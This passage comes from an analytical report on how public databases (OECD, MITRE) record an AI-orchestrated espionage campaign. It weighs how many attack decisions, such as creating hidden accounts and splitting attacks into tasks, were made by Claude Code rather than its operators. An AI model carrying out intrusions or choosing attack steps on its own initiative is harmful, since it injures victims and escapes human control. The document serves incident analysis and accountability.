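- what the investigators could not see, such as offline planning or other AI models
- a range for the model's share of each class of decision, with the number of decisions.

Some of this information could help criminals. A company that reveals exactly which activity it can't monitor shows misusers where they can avoid detection. A general statement such as "we have no records of how the group chose its victims" gives readers most of what they need and reveals little. Approval times and refusals are unlikely to help an attacker much, and investigators can omit victims' names and the details of the attack.

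Current entries in two public databases fall short of this standard. The OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks*, an incident monitor entry, contains an AI-generated summary of findings by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* covers the espionage campaign by GTG-1002.

| Item | OECD entry | MITRE entry |
|---|---|---|
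| Decisions | None listed | Techniques, with few decisions |
| Who proposed and chose | Missing | Missing, apart from one approval |
| Approval times and overrides | Missing | Missing |
| Kind of record | Names Google's group, but not its evidence | Cites published reports, but not the records behind them |
| What was not visible | Missing | Missing |
| Range | Missing; "minimal human involvement" | Missing; "minimal human involvement" |

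The OECD entry combines credential theft, attacks through software suppliers, and extortion over two years. An analyst couldn't calculate a delegation share from it even with better wording, because these are several operations with different people in charge. The monitor counts them as an incident because the use of AI led directly to harm. That is a sensible test for a database of harms, but it doesn't show how much judgment was delegated, since the harm would be the same whoever made the decisions.

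The MITRE entry is much more detailed and lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques. Most of the descriptions follow the pattern "the adversary used Claude Code to" do something, such as create a hidden account. The wording would be the same whether an operator ordered that account or Claude created it on its own initiative. The entry also says the operators broke the attacks into small tasks, but one passage in Anthropic's report says Claude did. Someone who read only the MITRE entry wouldn't know that this was in doubt.

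MITRE's entry shows that a person set the aim of espionage, but not who chose the organisations or made any of the four tactical decisions scored earlier. Based on this entry alone, the model's share would be 0–50% of the two strategic decisions and 0–100% of the tactical ones. Anthropic's report, with Graham's testimony about the victims, narrows this to 0% of the strategic decisions and 25–100% of the tactical ones. MITRE could supply much of the missing information by adding that people specified each target and had to approve the break-in, the use of stolen credentials and the data taken.
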